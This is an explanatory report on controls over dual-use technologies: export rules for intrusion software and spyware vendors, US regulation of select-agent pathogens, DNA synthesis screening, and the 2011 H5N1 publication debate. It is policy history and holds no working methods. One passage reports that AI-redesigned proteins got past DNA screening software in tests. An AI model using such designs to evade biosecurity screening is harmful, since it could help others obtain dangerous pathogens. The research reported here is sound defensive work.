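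Officials proposed to look favourably on most exports to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to commercial partners in friendly countries and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They would normally refuse a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities, and they could ask to see an applicant's source code. BIS apparently suspected the draft might cause trouble, because it asked companies whether the rule would harm their research or their ability to protect their networks.

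The proposed rule received almost 300 comments. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022), many argued that the entries covered more than the governments had intended and failed to describe the right items. Others objected to the number of licences that ordinary security work would need, or warned that the control on technology could cripple research. In September 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with. Such contests pay researchers for flaws and pass them to the manufacturers.

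The United States dropped the draft, since the main problem was in the international text, and went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 they published three changes:

- The entries for systems and software now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes an operator directing programs on other people's machines better than the old wording about operating and communicating.
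- The control on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure, meaning work on a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, or to the exchange of information needed to respond to an attack.
- Products that only deliver basic software updates were exempt.

The Boston researcher could now send her notes to the browser's developer without a licence.

### Licence Exception ACE, step by step

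BIS published a new US rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule requires a licence to export the controlled tools, but Licence Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) removes that requirement for most destinations.

An exporter first has to check whether the item is controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that exploits and published tools are not controlled, although the State Department's arms rules may cover military exploits. Running a testing tool on a foreign client's network from a server in the United States is not an export. Many commercial testing products contain encryption, so they stay under the older Licence Exception ENC. For the remaining tools, the current text of the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* amounts to four tests.

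1. **Is the destination under embargo?** ACE does not cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.
2. **Is the recipient part of a government, or acting for one?** If so, ACE is generally unavailable for countries in Group D, which the United States lists because of concerns about national security, nuclear, chemical, biological or missile technology, or because of an arms embargo.
3. **Is a private recipient in a country listed for national security or an arms embargo, such as China?** ACE then covers only "favorable treatment" recipients, vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
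4. **Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission?** If so, ACE is unavailable whoever the recipient is.

The recipients given favourable treatment are banks and other financial firms, insurers, civil health bodies, and subsidiaries of American companies. The 1998 rules allowed almost the same groups, plus online merchants, to buy strong encryption.

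A bank in New York can send a penetration-testing tool to its Shanghai branch without a licence, as long as the bank tests only systems whose owners have agreed. China is on the restricted lists, but banks receive favourable treatment. Even a Chinese state-owned bank appears to qualify, because the definition of a government recipient excludes anyone in the favourable-treatment category. The exception for banks in China does not cover equipment that monitors a whole country's internet traffic.

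A private researcher in Germany can receive the same tool without a licence. A private researcher in China generally cannot, unless the two sides are working on a particular flaw or attack and the researcher is responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. Exploits themselves are not controlled, so the sender can give the researcher in China a working exploit without a licence, even when the tool that makes or delivers it requires one. The rule on private recipients in China does not apply to deemed exports, so a Chinese researcher working in Boston could receive the tool there unless she was acting for her government.

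The sender therefore has to find out whom a researcher works for. One company told BIS that this would discourage cooperation with foreign researchers who report flaws for a reward. BIS kept the requirement because, without it, governments on the restricted lists could get the tools through freelancers.

Under ACE, French police can receive a tool for testing their own network. If the exporter knows they will use it to break into suspects' phones, the fourth test appears to rule ACE out even for France, because the suspects have not given permission and the text makes no exception for warrants. Israel is in Group D, so an exporter needs a licence to send its police any tool. Without a licence, the exporter can send them only the traces an attacker left on the systems of a favourable-treatment organisation, such as a bank, for use in an investigation.

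BIS removed the United Arab Emirates from Group D in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites military and commercial ties and the country's own export controls. Exports to Emirati police no longer need a licence merely because the police are a government body, though the fourth test still applies. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges over hacking operations they carried out for the Emirates. Prosecutors relied partly on the arms rules, which cover services, while the dual-use rules cover only goods, software and technology.

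Group D leaves out some countries where investigators have found spyware on the phones of government critics. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts neither Poland nor Serbia in it. Whether the controls restrict a sale to such governments depends almost entirely on what the exporter knows about their plans.

BIS expected the rule to add 170 licence applications a year, about half a percent of the number it handles, at an annual cost of $2,520. One commenter called that a gross underestimate but gave no other figure. BIS counted only the half-hour needed to submit each form, not the time companies spend working out whether they need to apply. Still, the 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, so the exemptions had probably met most of the earlier objections.

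### Hacking Team's Italian licences

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold police and intelligence agencies a program that took over phones and computers. Italy twice let the company keep exporting before the public knew much about its customers. In autumn 2014 the government blocked the company's sales abroad, citing human rights, but lifted the block after the company lobbied officials. Once the Wassenaar entries became European law, the economic development ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence, which covered many countries.

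In July 2015 an intruder published some 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails, contracts and source code. The files showed sales to Sudan and Ethiopia, among others. The sale to Sudan came before the new controls, so it was not a failure of the licensing system. But the ministry had granted the global licence to a company whose customers it could have investigated, and it did not revoke that licence until the spring of 2016. The leak and the resulting scandal probably influenced that decision more than anything in the licensing process did. After the revocation, Hacking Team needed separate permission for each sale outside the European Union.

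The leak also released exploits for previously unknown flaws in Adobe's Flash Player, and criminals were using them within days. A government licence had not made Hacking Team better at guarding its own tools. Its successor, Memento Labs, was still selling spyware in 2025.

### NSO Group and the American blacklist

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Because Pegasus is exported from Israel, the Israeli defence ministry licenses its sale, and US export controls seldom apply. In November 2021 the United States instead put NSO and another Israeli spyware firm, Candiru, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that officials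 would refuse such licences by default.

The listing restricted what NSO could buy but did not forbid it to sell. It also damaged the company's reputation and put pressure on Israel. According to Israeli press reports, Israel cut the number of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37 that month. American investors bought NSO in 2025, but it still operates from Israel under Israeli rules (Vicens, 2026, *More than a dozen Serbians targeted with mercenary spyware*).

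Abuse continued after the listing. Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that examines infected devices, found that someone had put Pegasus on a Serbian student's phone between December 2025 and January 2026. KSAT's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026) reports that the group later found Pegasus on the phone of Vladan Djokic, the rector of Belgrade's university and a prominent supporter of the protests. NSO says it sells only to governments. Serbian authorities have denied responsibility for earlier attacks, and Reuters could not establish who was behind the attacks on the students. According to Citizen Lab, Apple's security updates have since disabled the spyware on the student's phone, so a patch has protected other users from an attack that export controls did not prevent.

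Courts have imposed more direct limits. WhatsApp sued NSO for using its service to infect phones, and in October 2025 an American judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. The judge also cut the jury's punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The order prohibits the targeting itself, wherever the software comes from, but protects only WhatsApp's users.

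### Who can see what the customer does

NSO has long said that only its customers operate Pegasus and that its staff cannot see what those customers collect. In December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had full access to the information the previous government had gathered from him and others with Pegasus. Tusk, a political opponent of that government, published no evidence with the claim. But Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports that Amnesty International had studied NSO's internal documents and concluded that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitors customers' systems.

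If Amnesty is right, Pegasus is partly a hosted service, so NSO could notice some kinds of misuse and cut a customer off, and a licensing authority could require it to do so. NSO could also become liable for what its customers do, which gives it a reason to deny having access. Governments that license or buy such systems currently have no independent audit to establish whether the vendor has access.

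### Moving between countries

A spyware company can also choose where to be regulated. The US Treasury described Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, as "a complex international web of decentralized companies". Its founder, Tal Dilian, moved much of the business from Cyprus to Greece after Cypriot police began investigating his surveillance van in 2019. Greece later acknowledged that it had licensed a sale of Predator to Madagascar. Both countries are subject to the same EU dual-use regulation, but each issues its own licences.

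The United States answered with financial sanctions, which apply to named people wherever they work. In 2024 it sanctioned seven people linked to Intellexa, and on 30 December 2025 it removed three of them from the list but kept Dilian on it. The Treasury published no explanation. An unnamed official said each of the three had shown that they had taken steps to separate themselves from the group, according to Reuters' *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025). In MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives*, John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab asked when the three had stopped and what they were doing now.

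Poland has brought criminal cases against users of spyware. On 1 December 2026 its prosecutors announced that they had charged nine people in connection with Pegasus. Such cases can deter officials, but in Poland they could not proceed until the governing party lost power.

### Did the controls reduce abuse?

The FinFisher case in Germany is the clearest sign that export law can stop a spyware seller. The Munich company sold spyware to many governments. After campaigners filed a complaint, German investigators raided its offices in 2020, and it closed in 2022 following insolvency proceedings. The next year, prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without the licence that European law had required since the Wassenaar entries took effect. They alleged that the managers had used a Bulgarian company to disguise the sale. FinFisher's customers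 could still turn to Intellexa, NSO or other suppliers.

Nobody has shown that total abuse fell. Known infections are a poor measure because they are discovered only when a victim receives a warning or takes a phone to a specialist. On 13 August 2026 Apple warned people in 110 countries that spyware had probably targeted them, and it has now sent such warnings to people in more than 150 countries. These numbers may have grown because Apple has become better at detecting spyware, because governments are using more of it, or both.

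Information about sales is no better. Israel does not publish its individual licensing decisions. Exporters who use ACE, unlike many who use the encryption exception, don't have to report their sales to BIS, so outsiders cannot check whether the fourth test stops anyone. Even a full list of refusals would not show what the refused customers did next, and some may have bought from a company in another country.

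## Dangerous pathogens: registered laboratories and approved people

Export officials seldom learn what a refused buyer of hacking tools does next. American officials once knew even less about where dangerous pathogens went, because until 1997 federal law did not require laboratories to report sending bacteria or viruses to each other.

### Plague by mail order

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white separatist groups, ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, the world's largest repository of microorganisms. A telephone operator there became suspicious and alerted the authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. Police seized the vials while the bacteria were still freeze-dried and harmless.

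Having the bacteria was not illegal. According to the National Select Agent Registry, nobody needed a licence or registration to transfer pathogens within the United States at the time. Ohio prosecutors charged Harris with receiving stolen property, and he later pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that he was sentenced to 18 months' probation and ordered to stop saying he worked for the CIA.

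Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, wrote the rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (1996) and took effect the following April. It required any laboratory that sent or received a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on an official list, to register and document the transfer. A laboratory that already held a select agent and never shipped it did not have to register, so the government could track new shipments but had no inventory of existing stocks.

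### The anthrax letters and the laws of 2001 and 2002

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. Another 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Investigators had to find out for themselves which laboratories had the strain.

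Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act that October. The act regulated the possession of select agents for the first time, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* explains, and barred certain "restricted persons" from having them. According to a National Academies summary, it also made it a crime to possess any biological agent, listed or not, for an inappropriate reason. In June 2002 a second law, the Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, required everyone who held a select agent to register and the government to check the people with access. The final rules for human pathogens took effect in April 2005 (Federal Register, 2005).

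### How the Select Agent Program works

The health and agriculture departments run the Federal Select Agent Program together. They list agents that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, such as those that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and review the list every two years.

A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must tell the programme which agents it will hold, who will handle them, in which rooms and for what purpose. Inspectors then visit, and the laboratory gets a certificate that covers only that work. It must renew the certificate at least every three years and ask permission to amend it for significant changes. In 2024 officials approved 960 amendments, more than half of which changed the description of the research. Each transfer of an agent must be approved in advance, and the recipient must be registered.

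Everyone with access must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for anything that makes the applicant a restricted person. Approval lasts three years. Restricted persons include fugitives, illegal drug users, people unlawfully present in the United States, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, anyone who has been committed to a mental institution, and anyone convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison. Citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism are also restricted, unless they are permanent residents. Export law also considers nationality when a laboratory shares technology with foreign staff, but there the laboratory can apply for a licence.

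The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) records that officials later considered whether to rank the agents by bioterrorism risk. They created Tier 1, a group of agents that could do the most damage if misused. Laboratories that hold these agents need stronger physical security. They must also judge whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep watching for signs of trouble afterwards.

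Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release at once. A loss is a failure to account for an agent. A release is an exposure at work or an escape from the innermost containment, such as a spill or a bite from an infected animal. The latest annual report listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* covers 2024, and the Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures in it:

| Measure | 2024 |
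|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| Registered for Tier 1 agents | 119 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People refused as restricted persons | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the agent in the ninth. Someone could take a trace of a culture and grow more elsewhere without making the inventory wrong, so the absence of reported thefts does not show that none occurred.

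Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases, typically after handling a patient's sample without knowing what was in it. They also employed 876 of the 945 people who then received medical monitoring or treatment. Nobody fell ill. Laboratories reported finding listed agents in samples from patients, animals, plants and the environment 1,484 times that year, so registration cannot cover every place where these agents turn up.

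Only 18 people failed the FBI check, seven because they were in the country unlawfully and six because of convictions. Four appealed and lost. The number of failures has stayed between 10 and 30 a year since 2015, presumably because laboratories rarely put forward anyone they expect to fail.

The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public from regulated work since it began in 2003. This record excludes work with weakened strains that the rules exempt, and in 2009 a University of Chicago scientist died after becoming infected with one such strain of plague. Registered laboratories have also made serious mistakes. In 2015 the US Army disclosed that one of its laboratories in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax to other laboratories that expected dead samples.

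### The cost to research

Many scientists expected the new laws to drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010) by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They counted papers and authors and mapped which organisations published together. They used a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent as a control.

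By most measures the field grew, with more papers each year, new authors and more collaboration between organisations. American scientists published with foreign colleagues more often on Ebola but less often on anthrax. The decline occurred only in anthrax research that did not require live, dangerous bacteria, the kind of research the rules affected least. Authors also entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on the comparison bacterium.

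The largest change was in the number of papers produced per dollar. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that $1 million of funding had produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterwards. The average cost of a paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. Across both pathogens, the cost per paper rose roughly two- to five-fold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act*.

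The laws probably caused only part of this increase. After the letters, Congress spent heavily on defence against biological weapons, and some of that money paid for secure buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers. Papers also appear years after the grants that pay for them. The comparison bacterium did not attract a similar surge of funding, so it does little to separate the effect of the laws from the effect of the spending. But laboratories did have to pay for guards, locks, training and paperwork, and publication counts leave out projects that researchers abandoned before starting.

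### Bruce Ivins and the approved insider

The 1996 transfer rules were a response to an outsider who lied to get bacteria, but the FBI came to believe that an insider at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, sent the anthrax letters. Its suspect, Bruce Ivins, had worked there since 1980, mainly on anthrax vaccines, and had helped the FBI examine the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department then named him as the sole attacker, and it closed the case in February 2010.

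The scientific part of the case depended on a flask of spores in Ivins's care. Investigators collected about a thousand samples of the same strain from laboratories and looked for genetic variants they had found in the spores from the letters. The matching samples led back to the flask. The National Research Council reviewed this work at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It also found that the Justice Department had overstated the link.

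The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The department replied that its case also rested on other evidence, including the unusual hours Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory before the letters were posted. But well over a hundred other people had access to the flask. The FBI had also spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick scientist. It later cleared him, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

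If the FBI was right about Ivins, a records check would not have stopped him, because he had no criminal record and a good reason to work with anthrax. Abdul Qadeer Khan likewise had legitimate access to the centrifuge designs he took. Ivins kept working with select agents for years after the attacks, under the laws Congress passed in response. Psychiatrists who reviewed his sealed medical records for a 2011 report found a long history of mental illness that should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, had the army known about it. The FBI's check would show whether someone had been committed to a mental institution, but not years of private treatment.

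The suitability reviews for Tier 1 agents are meant to catch such cases. They depend on colleagues and supervisors noticing a change in someone they may have trusted for decades, and on staff admitting problems that could end their careers.

### Two repositories for smallpox

Smallpox has the shortest trusted list. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year, virus from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer who worked in the same building. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over. By 1984 only two official collections remained, at the CDC in Atlanta and in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia.

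WHO inspects both sites and must approve any research on the live virus. Its member states planned to destroy the collections in the 1990s but have repeatedly postponed doing so. Supporters of keeping them want to use the virus to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic methods in case smallpox returns. Opponents argue that the collections are the most likely source of a new outbreak.

The list had two weaknesses: the countries that held the virus could misuse it, and nobody could be sure the inventory was complete. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, said the Soviet Union had produced smallpox for weapons while it was a trusted guardian of the virus. For three decades, officials were also unaware of a third collection, inside the United States. In July 2014, staff clearing out a government storeroom in Bethesda, Maryland,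 found six vials of smallpox virus that were probably about sixty years old, and the CDC found live virus in two of them.

### Horsepox made from ordered DNA

The Canadian virologist David Evans and two colleagues showed that a laboratory could obtain a virus of this type without taking it from any collection. They built horsepox, a relative of smallpox not known to be dangerous to people, from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. *Science* reported the work in July 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published the paper the following January. The project cost around $100,000. A company involved in the research hoped to develop horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine.

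Critics said Evans's team had shown others how to recreate smallpox while pursuing a vaccine that the world did not clearly need. Two journals rejected the paper, including *Science*, which had already faced similar concerns over one of the 2011 bird flu papers. Evans replied that nobody should have been surprised by the result, since another team had made poliovirus from its chemical ingredients in 2002. Building such a virus still took an experienced team, and most people who wanted to copy the work would fail. But skilled people are much more common than smallpox collections, and guarding the two collections does not stop those people from building the virus themselves.

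### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory that wants to build a virus usually has to buy the DNA, so controls on suppliers could limit who can build one. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace American screening to the poliovirus work, after which private organisations developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

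The supplier compares each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If the software flags an order, staff check the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. Harris's order was discovered because a telephone operator had similar doubts about him. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes voluntary screening as useful but largely dependent on trust (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Screening costs money and delays orders, and a competitor that skips it may win the sale.

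The government first made screening a condition of research funding in April 2024. A year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main provisions:

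- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of genetic code, using a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
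- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years.

The health department will publish the list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers can order DNA without an FBI check, whereas the Select Agent Program requires the buyer to get government approval.

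Private companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from anyone. NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays further doubts that American experts expressed to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none saw all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that there are other ways to alter a pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work on time.

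Only Congress can extend the requirement to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), and the House has its own bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The manufacturers' support is partly self-interested, since many already pay for screening and some of their rivals do not. Neither bill had passed by mid-November.

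A legal requirement would not keep the screening software up to date. In October 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past the software in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared, but a supplier that had not installed them would still have missed those designs.

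American rules also apply only within the United States, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty requiring it. This incentive affects only suppliers that want American business, and someone turned away by a certified company would look for a supplier that does not screen.

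## The bird flu papers of 2011 and the attempt to share them only with approved readers

Registering laboratories and screening DNA orders can keep people from getting a pathogen, but readers can learn from a research paper how to make one more dangerous. In late 2011 the US government asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on bird flu. It planned to give the full versions to approved scientists and health officials, but it never managed to set up a list of them.

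### What the two groups had found

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, and nearly all of those who caught it had been close to infected poultry. About 60% of people known to have caught it died. Nobody knew whether the virus could ever spread easily between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, funded two groups to find out, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

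Both groups used ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu experiments. Working independently and by different methods, each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Kawaoka's virus combined the bird virus with a less dangerous flu strain and did not kill the ferrets. Fouchier's was closer to the natural bird virus and worried reviewers more.

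The government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts created after the anthrax letters. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes how the first eight members received the manuscripts by courier in October 2011, with orders to destroy them after reading. On 21 November the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended such a restriction before, and in 2005 it had supported full publication of papers on re-creating the 1918 flu virus. One member, Arturo Casadevall, disliked removing information but decided that the new experiments were too easy to copy.

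The advice was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* held back the bird flu papers while the debate continued. The National Security Agency's review of cryptography papers, which began in 1981, was not binding either.

### Why nobody could build the list

NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, issued on 20 December 2011, promised secure access for "those with a legitimate need". The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that the journals would consider cutting details from the papers only if such a system existed. Laboratories that test samples from birds and patients could use the details to recognise dangerous mutations, and the details might also help vaccine developers. Many of the people who needed the details were therefore in countries outside the United States where the virus was circulating.

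Somebody had to set the criteria for approving readers, judge applicants from many countries and run the system. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to pass on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

An approved scientist might reveal a mutation at a conference or in later published work. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that nobody had settled what penalty would prevent this, or how researchers who entered the field later would get access. Removing details from the papers would also have hidden less than it seemed to, because the methods were not new and experts could probably have worked out what was missing. Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

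Export rules normally exempt basic research, but only while researchers share the results openly. When the two groups reluctantly agreed to limited distribution, they lost that exemption. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the revised papers only after the American and Dutch governments had issued export licences. The experts read paper copies and had to return them. A permanent list would presumably have needed similar permission for each foreign reader and, under the deemed-export rule, for some foreign staff in American laboratories.

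Freedom-of-information laws in other countries were another obstacle. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that these laws and the export rules made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Presumably a foreign health ministry that received the full papers might have had to give them to anyone who asked.

In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, WHO's member states adopted an agreement on pandemic flu. Countries with outbreaks would share virus samples, and recipients would share the benefits of their research. WHO warned on 30 December that the new research must not undermine this agreement. To officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, removing details from the papers looked like withholding results their countries were owed. If those countries had stopped sending samples, health officials everywhere would have known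 less about how the virus was changing.

The physicists who circulated withheld fission papers in 1940 were mostly in one country, but flu researchers depended on samples and colleagues in countries that an American list might have excluded.

### Geneva in February, Bethesda in March

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and the shortened papers under tight security. In their report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they concluded that a system for selective access was not viable for these two papers because health officials needed the information soon. They preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. Most participants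 were academic flu researchers, who had professional reasons to favour openness. Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chair, also attended and was disappointed that the group opposed shortened versions (CIDRAP).

NIH then asked the board to review the papers again. On 29 and 30 March its members met at NIH in Bethesda, Maryland, read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. Some members had not understood until then that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air.

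The board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not directly help anyone make a virus that was both deadly and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could improve surveillance and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would make misuse possible in the near term. They doubted that health officials would benefit soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

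The board never ranked its reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the new evidence changed members' minds and how much the lack of a list did. Michael Imperiale, a member who voted for publication, said officials had told the board that sharing with only some people would not be possible. According to the board's later report, officials had not yet found a method but were still looking. In practice, members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and some who had wanted a middle course in November probably voted for publication because that course was no longer available.

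Collins and the health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The restriction delayed the papers by about half a year, and approved health officials got no early access because the government never set up the system to provide it.

### An export licence for a scientific paper

Fouchier's paper took longer partly because he also needed permission from the Dutch government. According to slides published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the row in the United States surprised Dutch officials, who saw an export licence as the only instrument they had. European rules on dual-use goods also cover technical information. The health minister, Edith Schippers, said that sending the details outside the European Union required a permit. That would include sending them to *Science*, which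 is based in Washington.

Fouchier argued that the work was basic scientific research, which the rules exempt, and first planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The government also had to act before he submitted the revised manuscript, because he expected that *Science* would then have a constitutional right to print it. He applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it in late April.

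Erasmus went to court to contest the principle of requiring a licence. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to demand one, because European law restricts the spread of biological weapons. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the judges read the exemptions narrowly to keep the controls effective, and held that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research.

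The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in the summer of 2015. (UNODA's slides give the date as 22 June, and Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) gives 15 July.) The court found that Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it, so the lower court had no dispute to judge. The annulment did not decide whether a paper like Fouchier's needs a licence. To get an answer, a researcher would apparently have to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution. American courts left a similar question open when the encryption cases of the 1990s ended.

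### What the two sides concluded

Keim said everyone had hated the plan to remove details, including the authors, the people who would not have received the data and the officials who could not work out how to share it. He and several other members still thought controlled access would have been the best choice for these papers. The six who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper had further complaints. David Relman of Stanford said he had too little time to assess some of the new data. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota wrote to NIH that the March presentations were one-sided in favour of publication. The board's director at NIH denied this.

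NIH had funded the research and managed the board, and several members held NIH grants. Imperiale admitted he had considered the risk of voting against his funder, though he said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute concerned, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Nobody has shown that funding affected the vote, but a board that decides who may read research would be easier to trust if it did not depend on the agency that paid for the work.

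The journals also drew different lessons. *Nature* commissioned its own risk assessment, then announced that it would not in future consider removing key details from any paper or limiting access to selected readers. *Science* supported an international system for sharing such details with people who needed to know them. The Congressional Research Service thought the US government could perhaps build such a system with enough money, since it already checked scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens. That would have solved the problem of identity checks in the United States, but not that of foreign law. In November 2012 the NSABB reported that the only choices were still open publication and severe restriction, such as classifying the research.

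### From restricting readers to restricting funding

Governments and researchers turned to the question of whether anyone should do such experiments at all. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the measures up to 2024.

| Date | Measure | Research affected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | Voluntary pause by 39 flu researchers, at first for 60 days | Making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals |
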